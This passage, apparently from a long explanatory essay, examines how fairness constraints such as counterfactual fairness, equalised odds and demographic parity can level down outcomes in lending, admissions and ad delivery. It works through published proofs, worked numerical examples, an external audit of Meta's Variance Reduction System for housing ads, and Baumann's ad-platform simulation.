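This result covers only deterministic cut-offs, which either always admit or always reject applicants with a given grade. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that the college can satisfy equalised odds by adding random error to A's grades until they are as unreliable as B's, then applying a cut-off of 3 to everyone. An applicant in A whose real grade is 3 then has a 50% chance of admission, and one whose real grade is 4 has an 84% chance. The college admits 4.2% of each group.

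No policy that satisfies equalised odds earns more. The groups have the same range of abilities, and equally able applicants have equal chances, so the college must earn the same amount per applicant in A as in B. The most it can earn in B is what the cut-off of 3 already gives. So a college that may use randomness does not refuse everyone under equalised odds, but it treats everyone as if their grades were as bad as the worst in its files:

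| Policy, for 10,000 applicants | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 779 | 4 | 250 |
| Equalised odds, with error added to A's grades | 412 | 4 | 98 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is partial levelling down. Group A loses almost half of its places, and B's admission rate stays where it was.

Adding error does not satisfy counterfactual fairness. Under the same policy, an applicant in A with a real grade of 2 has a 16% chance, but she would have had a 10% chance if she had been in B. Equalised odds compares people of equal ability by averaging over the grades they might have received, whereas counterfactual fairness must hold separately for every grade the college sees.

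### The general theorem

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in many other settings. In their example, a college sees each applicant's race and test score, and race affects scores through educational opportunities. The proof is short when there are finitely many kinds of applicant. Suppose there are two groups and every score is either high or low.

Start with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Say that these are the high scorers in A, with a chance of 60%, and that if they had belonged to B, 70% of them would have scored high and 30% low. Counterfactual fairness then requires

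$$0.6 = 0.7\,\pi(B,\text{high}) + 0.3\,\pi(B,\text{low}).$$

Neither chance on the right can be above 60%, because 60% is the highest chance anyone has. Their average can reach 60% only if both are 60%, so everyone in B has a 60% chance. The low scorers in A must have the same chance as the average of their counterfactual versions in B, which is also 60%. Everyone therefore has the same chance.

The argument would work just as well with 99% and 1% in place of 70% and 30%, because it needs only that both results be possible. But it requires exact equality. If the regulator tolerated a difference of 3 percentage points, low scorers in B could have a chance up to 10 points below the maximum when 30% of the counterfactual scores are low. If only 1% were low, the calculation would not limit the gap.

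The full theorem allows for information that group membership does not affect. Call this information $Z$. Suppose that every kind of applicant occurs with some probability, and that an applicant could have had any of the characteristics found in the other group among people with the same $Z$. Then every counterfactually fair policy has the form

$$\pi(x) = f(z),$$

so two applicants with the same $Z$ have the same chance. In the college example nothing plays the role of $Z$, because the only information besides race is the test score, and race affects it. If the college also knew each applicant's age, and age had no causal connection with race, it could admit people by age alone and would have to ignore their scores.

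A lender therefore approves everyone of a given age if the average reward at that age is positive, and refuses them all if it is negative. If 40-year-olds repay 85% of the time and 20-year-olds 70%, a lender that needs 80% to break even approves every 40-year-old and no 20-year-old, whatever their credit records. It refuses everyone only if no age group is profitable on average. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a related result for a model in which each counterfactual comes with fresh random error, such as the effect of a distracting neighbour on someone's homework. In that model, counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people who share the value of a variable computed from their features and group, so predictions can still vary with that variable.

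The condition about possible characteristics is stronger than necessary. Nilforoshan and colleagues give another proof that follows applicants through repeated changes of group, like the round trips above. If a chain of such changes can turn any kind of applicant into any other, the policy must give all applicants the same chance, even if no single change could turn one kind into every other. So a policy does not avoid this requirement just because a change of group could move a score by only a few points.

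### Forbidding only some causal paths

*Path-specific fairness* loosens counterfactual fairness by letting group membership influence decisions through some causal paths but not others. A college might accept that race affects how well prepared applicants are, but object to its effect on test scores through access to coaching. To check the criterion, an analyst changes the applicant's race in a causal model, recalculates only the variables on the forbidden paths, and sees whether the chance of admission changes. If the analyst forbids every path and compares applicants with identical information, the criterion becomes counterfactual fairness.

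Nilforoshan and colleagues state their theorem for path-specific fairness and report that forbidding the coaching path alone makes their college admit everyone with the same probability. But their proof has the college treat the counterfactual applicant as a member of the other group when it decides, which fits a constraint that also forbids the direct use of race. If the college may use race directly, as in some affirmative action policies, the argument shows only that everyone within a group has the same chance of admission, and that chance can differ between groups. A lender allowed to use group membership directly could approve everyone in a group with a positive average reward and refuse everyone in a group with a negative one.

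In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, a hospital hires staff using their medical qualifications and how much the interviewers like them. The constraint forbids group membership from affecting decisions directly or through the interviewers' opinions, but allows it to affect them through qualifications. If the interviewers mark one group down by a fixed amount, the hospital can satisfy the constraint by adding that amount back. Now suppose the interviewers have no overall bias, but would have formed a somewhat different random impression of the same applicant had she belonged to the other group. The theorem suggests that the hospital must then ignore the interviews completely, though the formal proof covers only finitely many kinds of applicant. Oddly, the constraint is therefore stricter when the interviewers are unbiased than when they have a predictable bias.

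### Lottery or denial

The colleges in Jørgensen and colleagues' and Nilforoshan and colleagues' examples can both choose only among constant policies, which give every applicant the same chance of admission. Jørgensen and colleagues' college admits nobody, while Nilforoshan and colleagues' college admits as many people as it has room for, because its reward is never negative. Its average reward is positive, so it raises everyone's chance until it reaches the cap on places, $b$.

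In a simulation of 100,000 hypothetical applicants, the college has places for half, so a lottery gives each applicant a 50% chance. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, repeat the exercise with a million applicants and places for a quarter. They plot each policy by how many members of the underrepresented group it admits and by the combined academic preparation of all the students it admits. The counterfactually fair policies form a straight line from admitting nobody to a lottery for all the places. Both totals increase along the line, so the college chooses the full lottery, even though it could do better on both without the constraint.

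A small change to the reward can reverse the outcome. Suppose half of all applicants would graduate and the college values each graduate at 1. If places cost nothing, the average admission is worth 0.5 and the college fills every place by lottery. If each place costs 0.6, the average admission is worth -0.1 and the college admits nobody.

Without a fairness constraint, it makes little difference whether a model represents scarcity as a penalty for each admission or as a cap on places. If the reward at the college with uneven grades changes from ability minus 1 to ability plus 1, and the college is limited to 783 places, it admits the same people as before, because they are still the 783 with the highest estimated ability. Under counterfactual fairness, the original college admits no one, but the college with the cap holds a lottery that gives everyone a 7.8% chance. The lottery almost doubles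 B's admission rate and lowers A's only slightly, so it redistributes places rather than levelling down. It also reduces the average ability of admitted students from about 1.3 to 0.

Under a constraint that permits only constant policies, the choice between a cap and a cost can determine whether hundreds of people get places or none do. A modeller might make that choice for convenience, without expecting it to matter.

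### When each applicant has a single counterfactual

The theorem fails if changing an applicant's group would change their score by a fixed, known amount. Suppose that everyone in B would have scored exactly 10 points more in A. The college can then set a cut-off of 80 for A and 70 for B. Anyone who passes in one group would have passed in the other, so the policy is counterfactually fair and still uses scores. The proof no longer works because a high scorer in A has only one possible counterpart in B, and the averaging argument doesn't apply to anyone else in B.

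*Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies a wider class of models in which each person has exactly one counterfactual version. Counterfactual fairness then requires only that the two versions receive the same prediction. The paper proves that the most accurate fair prediction is the average of the best unconstrained predictions for the two versions, weighted by group size.

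A lender with two equally large groups now faces the trade-offs of the previous section separately for each pair of applicants. If an applicant in A has a 90% chance of repaying and her counterpart in B has a 75% chance, the average is 82.5%, which is above the break-even point of 80%, so the lender approves both. If the counterpart has a 60% chance, the average is 75% and the lender refuses both. The lender now denies everyone only if every pair is unprofitable, which is much less likely than an unprofitable average across all applicants.

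Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such fixed counterfactuals to be the exception, because race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that differ from person to person. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, support this with a theorem about models whose variables take discrete values, such as grades from A to F. In almost all of these models, a counterfactually fair rule can use only information that group membership does not affect. If group membership affects everything the decision-maker knows, only constant rules remain. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that restricting a system to unaffected features may be impractical when there are none.

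"Almost all" here means that if someone picked the probabilities in a model at random, the chance of hitting an exception would be zero. But analysts don't pick models at random, and they may well choose one with fixed counterfactuals because it is easier to work with. Zhou and colleagues say their assumption simplifies the theory, and they expect their method to work in practice when the assumption holds only approximately. However, the theorem about constant policies does not apply to approximate fairness, which is a different requirement.

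A college cannot tell from its data which kind of model is right. In another example from Jørgensen and colleagues, grades are biased against one group by a known amount, and each applicant has two random errors, one for each group they might have belonged to, with correlation σ. If σ is exactly 1, the errors are the same, and a college that corrects for the bias and then admits the best applicants is counterfactually fair. For any smaller σ, even 0.99, only constant policies are counterfactually fair. No college can measure σ, because nobody receives a grade as a member of both groups. Two analysts could therefore agree on every fact in the records of a college with a negative average reward, but the one who assumed σ was 1 would recommend admitting the ablest applicants, and the one who assumed it was 0.99 would recommend admitting nobody.

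## Does a stricter fairness constraint always help some group?

No, a stricter constraint can make one group worse off without helping the other. It can also make both groups worse off, even if many people still receive the benefit.

Suppose the regulator in the opening example lets the two approval rates differ by up to ε, the *tolerance*. A loan to a member of A earns £50 on average, and a loan to a member of B loses £100. If ε is 40 percentage points, the lender approves 40% of A and nobody in B. If the regulator cuts ε to 20 points, the lender approves 20% of A and still nobody in B. Each cut reduces A's loans and the lender's profit without helping B, so the outcome under the looser rule Pareto-dominates the outcome under the stricter one. When ε reaches zero, the lender refuses everyone.

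### Tightening the tolerance in a trained classifier

Hu and Chen (2020), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, traced what happens to two groups as ε shrinks. Their decision-maker uses a *support vector machine*, which learns from past cases to sort people into two classes. It gives each person a score, $\theta^\top x + b$, and classifies them as positive if the score is above zero. Training also tries to keep people out of a strip on either side of the boundary, called the *margin*, where scores lie between −1 and 1. The machine solves

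$$\min_{\theta,b}\; \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \max\{0,\,1-y_i(\theta^\top x_i+b)\}$$

subject to

$$\left|\frac1n\sum_i (z_i-\bar z)(\theta^\top x_i+b)\right|\le\varepsilon.$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the person truly belongs to the positive class and −1 if not. A small $\theta$ gives a wide margin, and $C$ sets the penalty for people who land inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. In the constraint, $z_i$ is 1 for members of one group and 0 for the other, and $\bar z$ is its average. The constraint limits how far the groups' average scores differ. With groups of equal size, an ε of 0.05 lets the averages differ by up to 0.2. A limit on average scores is easier to compute with than a limit on approval rates, but two groups with the same average score can still have different approval rates.

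Hu and Chen assume that everyone wants a positive classification, and they measure a group's welfare as the share of its members who get one. They then track a number $\mu_i$ for each person, which measures how strongly that person influences the boundary. It is zero for people safely on the correct side and at its maximum, $C$, for people who incur a penalty. These numbers change linearly with ε between *breakpoints*, the values of ε at which someone enters or leaves the edge of the margin.

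Hu and Chen find that between breakpoints, a smaller ε changes nobody's classification, while the decision-maker's loss stays the same or rises. The stricter constraint is therefore weakly worse and helps neither group. At some breakpoints, the next person reclassified loses a positive classification and nobody gains one, so the stricter constraint is strictly worse. Each such step takes a positive classification from only one group, but a series of them can harm both. Hu and Chen conclude that anyone who always prefers the smaller ε will sometimes choose an outcome that every party likes less.

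However, the proofs wrongly treat everyone whose $\mu_i$ equals $C$ as misclassified. $\mu_i$ also equals $C$ for people who are on the correct side of the boundary but too close to it. If a creditworthy applicant's score drops from 1.1 to 0.9, she has lost her positive classification according to the proofs, although her score is still above zero. Her score could also fall below zero between two breakpoints, where no classification is supposed to change. These proofs therefore don't establish the general conclusion, although it is correct, as an example with credit scores will show.

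Hu and Chen tested the method on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records often used to test classifiers. The classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and Hu and Chen imagine a lender using the prediction to grant credit. The constraint had no effect once ε reached about 0.175. Below that, tightening it generally gave women more positive classifications and men fewer, but neither trend was steady, and over some ranges of ε both groups lost positive classifications. Someone who cared about welfare might prefer the looser constraint at an ε of about 0.045 to the tighter one at about 0.015. Their algorithm counts positive classifications using $\mu_i$, so these comparisons have the same weakness as the proofs.

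### When the disadvantaged group is safe

Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They study a bank that maximises profit while a regulator requires it to give two groups the same average welfare. This requirement is demographic parity if every loan is worth the same to every borrower. They prove that the constraint never makes the disadvantaged group worse off, where the disadvantaged group is the one with lower welfare when the bank faces no constraint.

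Suppose the bank would approve 60% of A and 40% of B without a fairness constraint. These are the most profitable rates for each group, and profit from a group never rises as its rate moves further from its best level. If the bank had to choose a common rate, it would gain nothing by going above 60%, because 60% would be at least as profitable in both groups. The same argument rules out going below 40%. The common rate therefore lies between the two, so B's approval rate doesn't fall. Ben-Porat and colleagues also show that everyone in B who would have received a loan without the constraint still receives one.

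This is consistent with the lender that refuses everyone. Without the constraint, that lender approves all of A and none of B, so the common rate under the constraint can be anything from 0% to 100%. It can be 0% only because the lender already approved no one in B.

The proof assumes that the bank can treat the groups differently, but Hu and Chen's machine applies one rule to everybody. For example, suppose a lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. In both groups, applicants with high credit scores repay 95% of the time, those with medium scores 85%, and those with low scores 60%, so loans to them are worth 0.75, 0.25 and −1 on average. Group A has 20 high scorers, 60 medium and 20 low. Group B has 10 high, 30 medium and 60 low.

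| Largest permitted gap in approval rates | May the lender use group membership? | Loans in A | Loans in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Yes or no | 80 | 40 | 45 |
| 20 points | Yes | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 points | No | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 0 points | Yes | 40 | 40 | 35 |
| 0 points | No | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |

If the lender can use group membership, it narrows the gap by refusing some medium scorers in A. If it can't, it has to refuse medium scorers in both groups. A has twice as many of them, so the gap shrinks, but each group loses half its loans. If no gap is allowed, the best policy is to approve all the high scorers, none of the medium scorers and a quarter of the low scorers. Approving low scorers helps close the gap because most of them are in B.

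So a rule against using group membership can turn a constraint that protects B into one that harms it. This is a practical problem because separate thresholds for each group may face legal challenges, as Liu and colleagues note.

Forbidding a lender to use group membership can be enough by itself to make it refuse everyone. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and half of each group rents while the other half owns homes. Renters repay 90% of the time in A and 50% in B, while homeowners repay 50% of the time in A and 90% in B. The lender needs a repayment rate of 80%. If it sees group membership, it approves A's renters and B's homeowners. If it doesn't, it expects 70% of renters and 70% of homeowners to repay, so it refuses everyone. Ben-Porat and colleagues note that a bank forbidden to use group membership may harm both groups in this way.

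### Equalising the wrong thing

The guarantee for the disadvantaged group also depends on the regulator knowing what borrowers value. In an example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, every borrower values a loan equally, but the regulator imposes equality of opportunity, which counts only loans to people who will repay.

Suppose each group has 300 applicants, divided equally into three types. In the first group, two types repay 75% of the time and the third repays 25% of the time. In the second group, one type always repays and the other two never do. The bank earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above two thirds. It therefore makes 200 loans in the first group and 100 in the second.

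The second group gets fewer loans, but the bank already approves everyone in it who would repay, compared with six sevenths of those who would repay in the first group. The bank could equalise these shares by lending to the riskiest type in the first group, but it would lose 1.25 on each loan. It loses less by turning away a seventh of the reliable borrowers in the second group. The second group's loans then fall from 100 to about 86 while the first group keeps all 200, and the gap in approval rates grows from 33 to 38 percentage points.

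This can happen because the group that is disadvantaged by the regulator's measure may not be the one that is disadvantaged by the borrowers' own preferences. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that if it is the same group, the constraint can't harm that group. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know exactly how much each borrower values a loan. If its estimates are all within a factor of 1.2 of the true values, it identifies the right group whenever one group's estimated welfare is more than 1.44 times the other's.

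### Harm from too many loans

So far, we have assumed that a loan always benefits the borrower. Liu and colleagues studied cases where a loan can leave the borrower worse off. In those cases, a fairness constraint can harm a group by making the bank lend to members who are unlikely to repay.

Suppose group A has 900 applicants who each repay 90% of the time. Group B has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay 90% of the time and 80 repay 35%. The lender again earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. As in the first section, repaying raises a credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 50. Without a constraint, the lender approves all of A and the 20 strong applicants in B, and the average score in B rises by 8 points.

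Under demographic parity, the lender would lose a lot by turning away A's profitable borrowers, so it approves everyone in both groups. Its profit falls from 460 to 280. B's approval rate rises from 20% to 100%, but its average credit score now falls by 4 points. The lender adopts the same policy under equality of opportunity. Hu and Chen's measure counts positive classifications, so it records a large gain for B.

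Liu and colleagues' *outcome curve* plots the average change in a group's score against the share of the group that the bank approves. In this example, B's curve rises until the bank has approved the 20 strong applicants, then falls. Beyond 20%, B does worse than it would without the constraint, which they call *relative harm*. Beyond about 73%, B's average score falls below its starting level, which they call *active harm*. They prove that an unconstrained bank never causes active harm if, as in this example, the chance of repayment must be higher for a loan to make a profit on average than for it to raise the borrower's score on average. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and in some cases only demographic parity lowers it.

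A small group B makes total denial less likely but excessive lending more likely, because the lender can easily cover its losses on that group. Liu and colleagues also find that fairness constraints cause harm in fewer cases if the bank underestimates how often the disadvantaged group repays, because some of the borrowers it considers too risky are in fact good risks.

The example also shows a limit of Ben-Porat and colleagues' guarantee, which assumes that every type of applicant benefits from a loan on average. They write that this assumption can be relaxed, but the result about disagreeing measures would then be false. B is disadvantaged in both the number of loans and the change in credit scores, yet demographic parity leaves its members with lower scores than they would have had without it.

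### Worse for every decision-maker

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove a broader result about dominance, but they consider the preferences of a range of possible decision-makers, whereas Hu and Chen consider those of groups of applicants and a single decision-maker. The possible decision-makers all value graduation but differ in how much they value diversity. A policy is *strongly* Pareto-dominated if there is another policy that stays within the number of places and that all of them would strictly prefer.

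Their Theorem 1 covers several causal fairness criteria, including counterfactual fairness and a causal form of equalised odds. It shows that, for almost every population of applicants, every policy that satisfies one of these criteria is strongly dominated. A companion result extends this to ordinary equalised odds.

Like "almost all" in the previous section, "almost every" means that a population picked at random has no chance of being an exception. A population here is a list of shares, one for each combination of race, test score and whether the applicant would graduate. Continuous test scores would need infinitely many shares, for which no ordinary measure of volume exists. Nilforoshan and colleagues therefore use *prevalence*, a mathematical theory that extends "almost every" to such cases.

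The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow for the causal form of equalised odds. This form requires the college to admit the same share of each race among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and likewise among those who wouldn't.

1. The only policies that can escape dominance fill the available places and admit the most promising applicants in each group, using a cut-off for each. Once the college sets one group's cut-off, the requirement about future graduates fixes the other's, and the number of places then fixes both. At most one candidate policy is left.
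2. The candidate must also treat the groups equally among people who would not graduate, and the college has no cut-off left to adjust. If the shares happen to match, a slight change in the population, moving some of these people across a cut-off, breaks the match. Nilforoshan and colleagues choose the changes so that no new candidate appears.
3. They then use the theory of prevalence to show that, across all populations, such lucky matches are negligibly rare.

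This argument doesn't apply to demographic parity, which imposes only one equality that a college can satisfy with separate cut-offs. A decision-maker who values diversity enough may choose parity without being required to. The theorem also assumes that rewards vary continuously, with no large blocks of applicants who are worth exactly the same, so it doesn't directly cover the lending examples above. Nor does it measure the size of the loss. A policy counts as dominated even if the alternative would produce only one more graduate and one more student from the underrepresented group.

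Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the simulation from the previous section, in which 100,000 applicants compete for 50,000 places. A third of the applicants belong to the underrepresented group and have had fewer educational opportunities on average. Their equations imply an average test score of 51 in this group and 60 in the other. For a student with average preparation for their group, admission raises the chance of graduating, whether from this college or another, from 38% to 50% in the underrepresented group and from 62% to 73% in the other.

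For each causal criterion tested, the best policy that satisfied it was strongly dominated. Counterfactual fairness forces the college to hold a lottery, which admits about 16,700 members of the underrepresented group. If the college instead admitted the highest-scoring half of each group, it would admit the same number from the underrepresented group and produce more graduates. It could then admit a few more members of that group and still produce more graduates than the lottery would.

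Low-scoring applicants would disagree that this is better, because the lottery gives them a 50% chance of admission and the alternative gives them none. By Hu and Chen's measure, neither group gains or loses when the college replaces the lottery by admitting the highest-scoring half of each group, because it still admits 50% of both. When every policy fills the same number of places, no change of policy can lower both groups' admission rates, because a place that one group loses goes to the other. The decision-makers also credit the college with an admitted student's whole chance of graduating, including the chance the student would have had elsewhere. Ranking applicants by how much admission raises their chance of graduating might produce a different order.

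### When people respond to the rule

People may also change their behaviour depending on what they stand to gain. A constraint that equalises this gain between groups can raise it for one group or lower it for the other, depending on how hard it is for people to qualify.

Suppose an insurer saves £70 on each driver who takes a safety course, and gives a £100 discount to some of those who take it. The course costs members of group A £30 each in time and travel, so they take it if they have at least a 30% chance of the discount. It costs members of group B £60 each, so they need at least a 60% chance. The insurer offers each group the smallest chance that gets its members to take the course, and earns £40 per driver in A and £10 per driver in B.

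Now a regulator requires the insurer to offer the same chance to everyone who takes the course. Offering 60% would earn £10 per driver in each group, or £20 for each pair of one driver from A and one from B. Offering 30% would earn £40 per pair, all of it from A, because drivers in B would stop taking the course. The insurer therefore offers 30%. Nothing changes for A, but the share of B receiving the discount falls from 60% to zero.

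If the course cost members of B only £40, the insurer would earn more, £60 per pair, by offering everyone a 40% chance. A's chance would then rise from 30% to 40%, and B's would stay the same. The rule helps A when the course costs members of B less than £50, and takes the discount away from B when it costs them more.

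## Has the effect been observed in real systems?

The effect has been observed in real systems, but only in a partial form. In tests of Meta's advertising system, a fairness rule for housing ads reduced the number of people who saw an ad, sometimes in both of the groups compared. A simulation of an advertising platform has produced total denial, but the tests of Meta's system did not.

### The Meta settlement

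Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, decides which users see each ad. Earlier audits found that it could deliver job and housing ads unevenly by race and gender even when advertisers had not targeted users by either. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case alleging discrimination in housing ads, and agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts who sees an ad while it is running. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analysed the terms of the settlement and tested the system by buying ads.

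An *impression* is one showing of an ad to one user. For each ad, the settlement compares a group's share of the ad's impressions, $d_g$, with its share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days, $e_g$. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and saw at least one ad of any kind in that period. The ad's *variance*, which is not the statistical quantity of that name, is

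$$\frac12\sum_g |e_g-d_g|.$$

Suppose men and women each account for half of the eligible audience's impressions, but 400 of an ad's 1,000 impressions go to men and 600 to women. The variance is ½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, so 10% of the ad's impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

Among housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the settlement required Meta to keep the gender variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of ads, and the race variance to 10% or less for 81%. This rule is close to demographic parity with a tolerance, except that it counts impressions instead of people.

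Like demographic parity, it sets no minimum. Meta could bring the variance in the example down to zero in at least three ways:

| Policy | Impressions to men | Impressions to women | Total | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 400 | 600 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Move 100 impressions from women to men | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 0% |
| Show the ad to more men | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 0% |
| Show the ad to fewer women | 400 | 400 | 800 | 0% |

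The last policy is partial levelling down, and it complies with the settlement as well as the others do. The outside reviewer who checks Meta's compliance receives the number of impressions for each ad but no information about costs. The reviewer also can't tell how many impressions an ad would have had without the correction.

The targets do not cover total denial, because they apply only to ads with at least 300 impressions, and an ad with no impressions has no shares to compare. If Meta cut an ad from 1,000 impressions to 200, the ad would no longer be counted. Imana and colleagues do not report that Meta does this.

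They do identify two other gaps in the terms. In the example above, an ad that Meta shows once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero, although far more men have seen it. Every ad also counts equally towards the targets, however many impressions it receives. In a sample of almost 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads vary as much in size, Meta could meet the 81% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected.

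### Thirty-six pairs of ads

Whenever Meta has space to show a user an ad, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. An ad's chance of winning depends on its bid, its quality and the user's predicted response. Meta usually sets the bid for the advertiser. VRS periodically measures the variance of a housing ad, then raises or lowers its bids for particular users to bring the audience closer to the target. Advertisers can't see these adjustments.

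To measure the effect of VRS, Imana and colleagues ran the same ad twice, once with a label declaring it a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once without. Two of their six ads were for education, and the others were for a hair product, golf, insurance and financial products. Three repetitions for race and three for gender made 36 pairs. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Meta does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so Imana and colleagues chose Black voters from some parts of the state and white voters from others, then inferred viewers' race from their location.

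VRS reduced variance. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. There was less gender variance to correct, since it was already below 5% without VRS in 15 of 18 pairs.

These figures are partly circular. Imana and colleagues couldn't see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to look close to the target. But the estimates roughly match each group's share of the listed voters whom Meta could link to an account. Black users, for example, made up 42% by the first method and 43% by the second. VRS therefore probably did reduce racial variance.

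VRS also reduced ads' *reach*, the number of different people who saw each ad. Mean reach fell by 9.82%, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02% on average. These are largely the same finding, because the budget was fixed. If $20 reaches 9.82% fewer people, each person costs about 11% more.

A fall in total reach does not prove levelling down, since one group might still have gained. Imana and colleagues therefore looked more closely at the hair product ad, which they expected Meta to show mainly to Black women. In four of the six pairs, VRS reduced the ad's reach in both groups compared. In a fifth, reach fell substantially in one group without a corresponding gain in the other. Three of the four pairs in which both groups lost compared men with women. VRS corrects for race and gender together, so its adjustments for race may have caused some of those losses.

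This is partial levelling down, since many people in every group still saw the ad. But in the four pairs both groups lost, which is worse than the usual example, where the disadvantaged group keeps what it had. Ben-Porat and colleagues' guarantee for the disadvantaged group may not apply here, because VRS receives only a numerical summary of each user, not their race or gender. The fixed budget may also explain why both groups lost, because when an ad becomes more expensive to deliver, the same money can buy less exposure for everyone.

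### How far the result extends

The ad budgets were small, and an advertiser who spends thousands of dollars over several weeks might lose a larger or smaller share of its audience than one who spends $20 in a day. VRS also took a few hours to start working, so part of each budget went on impressions it had not corrected.

The two ads in each pair went to different voters. This stopped them from bidding against each other, but other advertisers may have competed harder for one audience than for the other. Repeating each comparison on three random audiences reduces this problem. It remains a concern for the result about both groups losing, which depends on only six pairs.

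None of the ads was actually for housing. Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads, so Imana and colleagues could not run an unlabelled copy of one without breaking its rules. They chose ads that Meta was likely to deliver unevenly, so an ordinary ad for a flat might need less correction and lose less reach. The comparison would also include the effects of anything else Meta does differently for ads with the housing label. The 9.82% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what housing advertisers lose, but it is good evidence that VRS can reduce exposure.

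Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it seems to have less effect. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With an employment or credit label, 55–60% was Black, close to the 60–65% without a label. The variance under the employment and credit labels stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads.

### Splitting the budget

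Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler way to balance an audience. They split $20 equally among four campaigns, aimed at white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used VRS and targeted all four groups. They again ran 36 comparisons, using the same six ads.

In the vast majority of comparisons, splitting the budget reached more Black users, more white users, more men and more women than VRS did. The total budget was the same, so splitting it also cost less per person reached. Imana and colleagues plot the results for each pair of campaigns but give no average gain.

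Equal spending can produce unequal exposure. If a white user costs twice as much to reach as a Black user, equal budgets reach half as many white users as Black users. A split campaign might therefore miss the settlement's targets, and Imana and colleagues don't offer it as a finished solution. But a wider gap can't by itself explain why every group gained, because at fixed prices, spending more on one group would leave less for the others. VRS must have been spending more per person than necessary, so at least some of the lost exposure was avoidable.

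Advertisers usually can't split a budget by race because they don't know the race of the users they target. Meta could do this for them with the race estimates it already makes for VRS from surnames and postcodes.

### When total denial is the best policy in a simulation

Outside researchers can't run Meta's system under different fairness rules. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, simulates a simpler platform that decides, for each user, whether to show an ad for an opportunity such as a job. If the platform shows the ad, it earns α when the user clicks, which happens with probability $p$. If it shows something else, it earns β. The reward for showing the ad, relative to refusing, is therefore

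$$\alpha p-\beta,$$

and without a constraint the platform shows the ad to users whose chance of clicking exceeds β/α.

In one scenario, men and women are equally likely to click, with an average chance of about 4.8%. A click earns 0.2, and the alternative is worth 0.03 when the user is a man, so the platform shows the ad to men with more than a 15% chance of clicking. Baumann then raises the value of the alternative for women, to represent other advertisers competing to reach them. If that value is 0.1, the platform shows the ad only to women with more than a 50% chance of clicking. Women then see fewer job ads than men, even though they are just as interested and nobody has targeted men.

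The next table shows what Baumann's assumptions imply for two groups of equal size. In the last column, the total number of impressions must also stay the same as without the fairness constraint.

| Value of the alternative for a woman | Men who see the ad, no constraint | Women who see the ad, no constraint | Each group under demographic parity | Each group under parity with total impressions fixed |
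|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.10 | 9.0% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.20 | 9.0% | 0% | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.30 | 9.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.37 | 9.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% |

As competition for women increases, the platform satisfies parity by showing the ad to fewer men. In the middle rows, some women still gain, so this is redistribution. In the last row, the platform shows the ad to nobody, which is total denial.

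The condition from the lending example predicts when the platform does best by showing the ad to nobody. Showing the ad to the most valuable man, one who is certain to click, is worth 0.2 − 0.03 = 0.17. Showing it to a woman who is certain to click is worth 0.2 minus the value of the alternative. With equal groups, showing the ad to nobody is optimal when these two rewards add up to zero or less, so the alternative must be worth at least 0.37. Baumann tested only ten values and reports that showing the ad to nobody is best from 0.353 upwards. At 0.353, the formula gives an optimum of showing the ad to about 0.2% of each group.

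Total denial therefore requires extreme competition in this model. The alternative must be worth about 12 times as much for a woman as for a man, and almost twice as much as a guaranteed click on the job ad. Baumann also found levelling down in a scenario that combined this competition with a lower chance of clicking among women.

Fixing the total number of impressions removed the effect. The platform could no longer comply by showing the ad less often, so it had to move impressions from men to women. The quota therefore shifts the burden from users to the platform. The platform's loss from the fairness constraint keeps growing as competition to show ads to women increases, whereas without the quota it eventually shrinks, because the platform can then comply at little loss by showing the ad to almost nobody. Baumann warns that a real platform might pass this cost on to advertisers unless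 regulators prevented it.

The simulation explains why a platform might withdraw an ad from the group that sees it most, but not why both groups lost exposure in some of the Meta tests. Baumann's simulation gives the platform every user's gender and sets no limit on the advertising budget, so parity never reduces the share of women who see the ad.

### Image classifiers and the no-harm test

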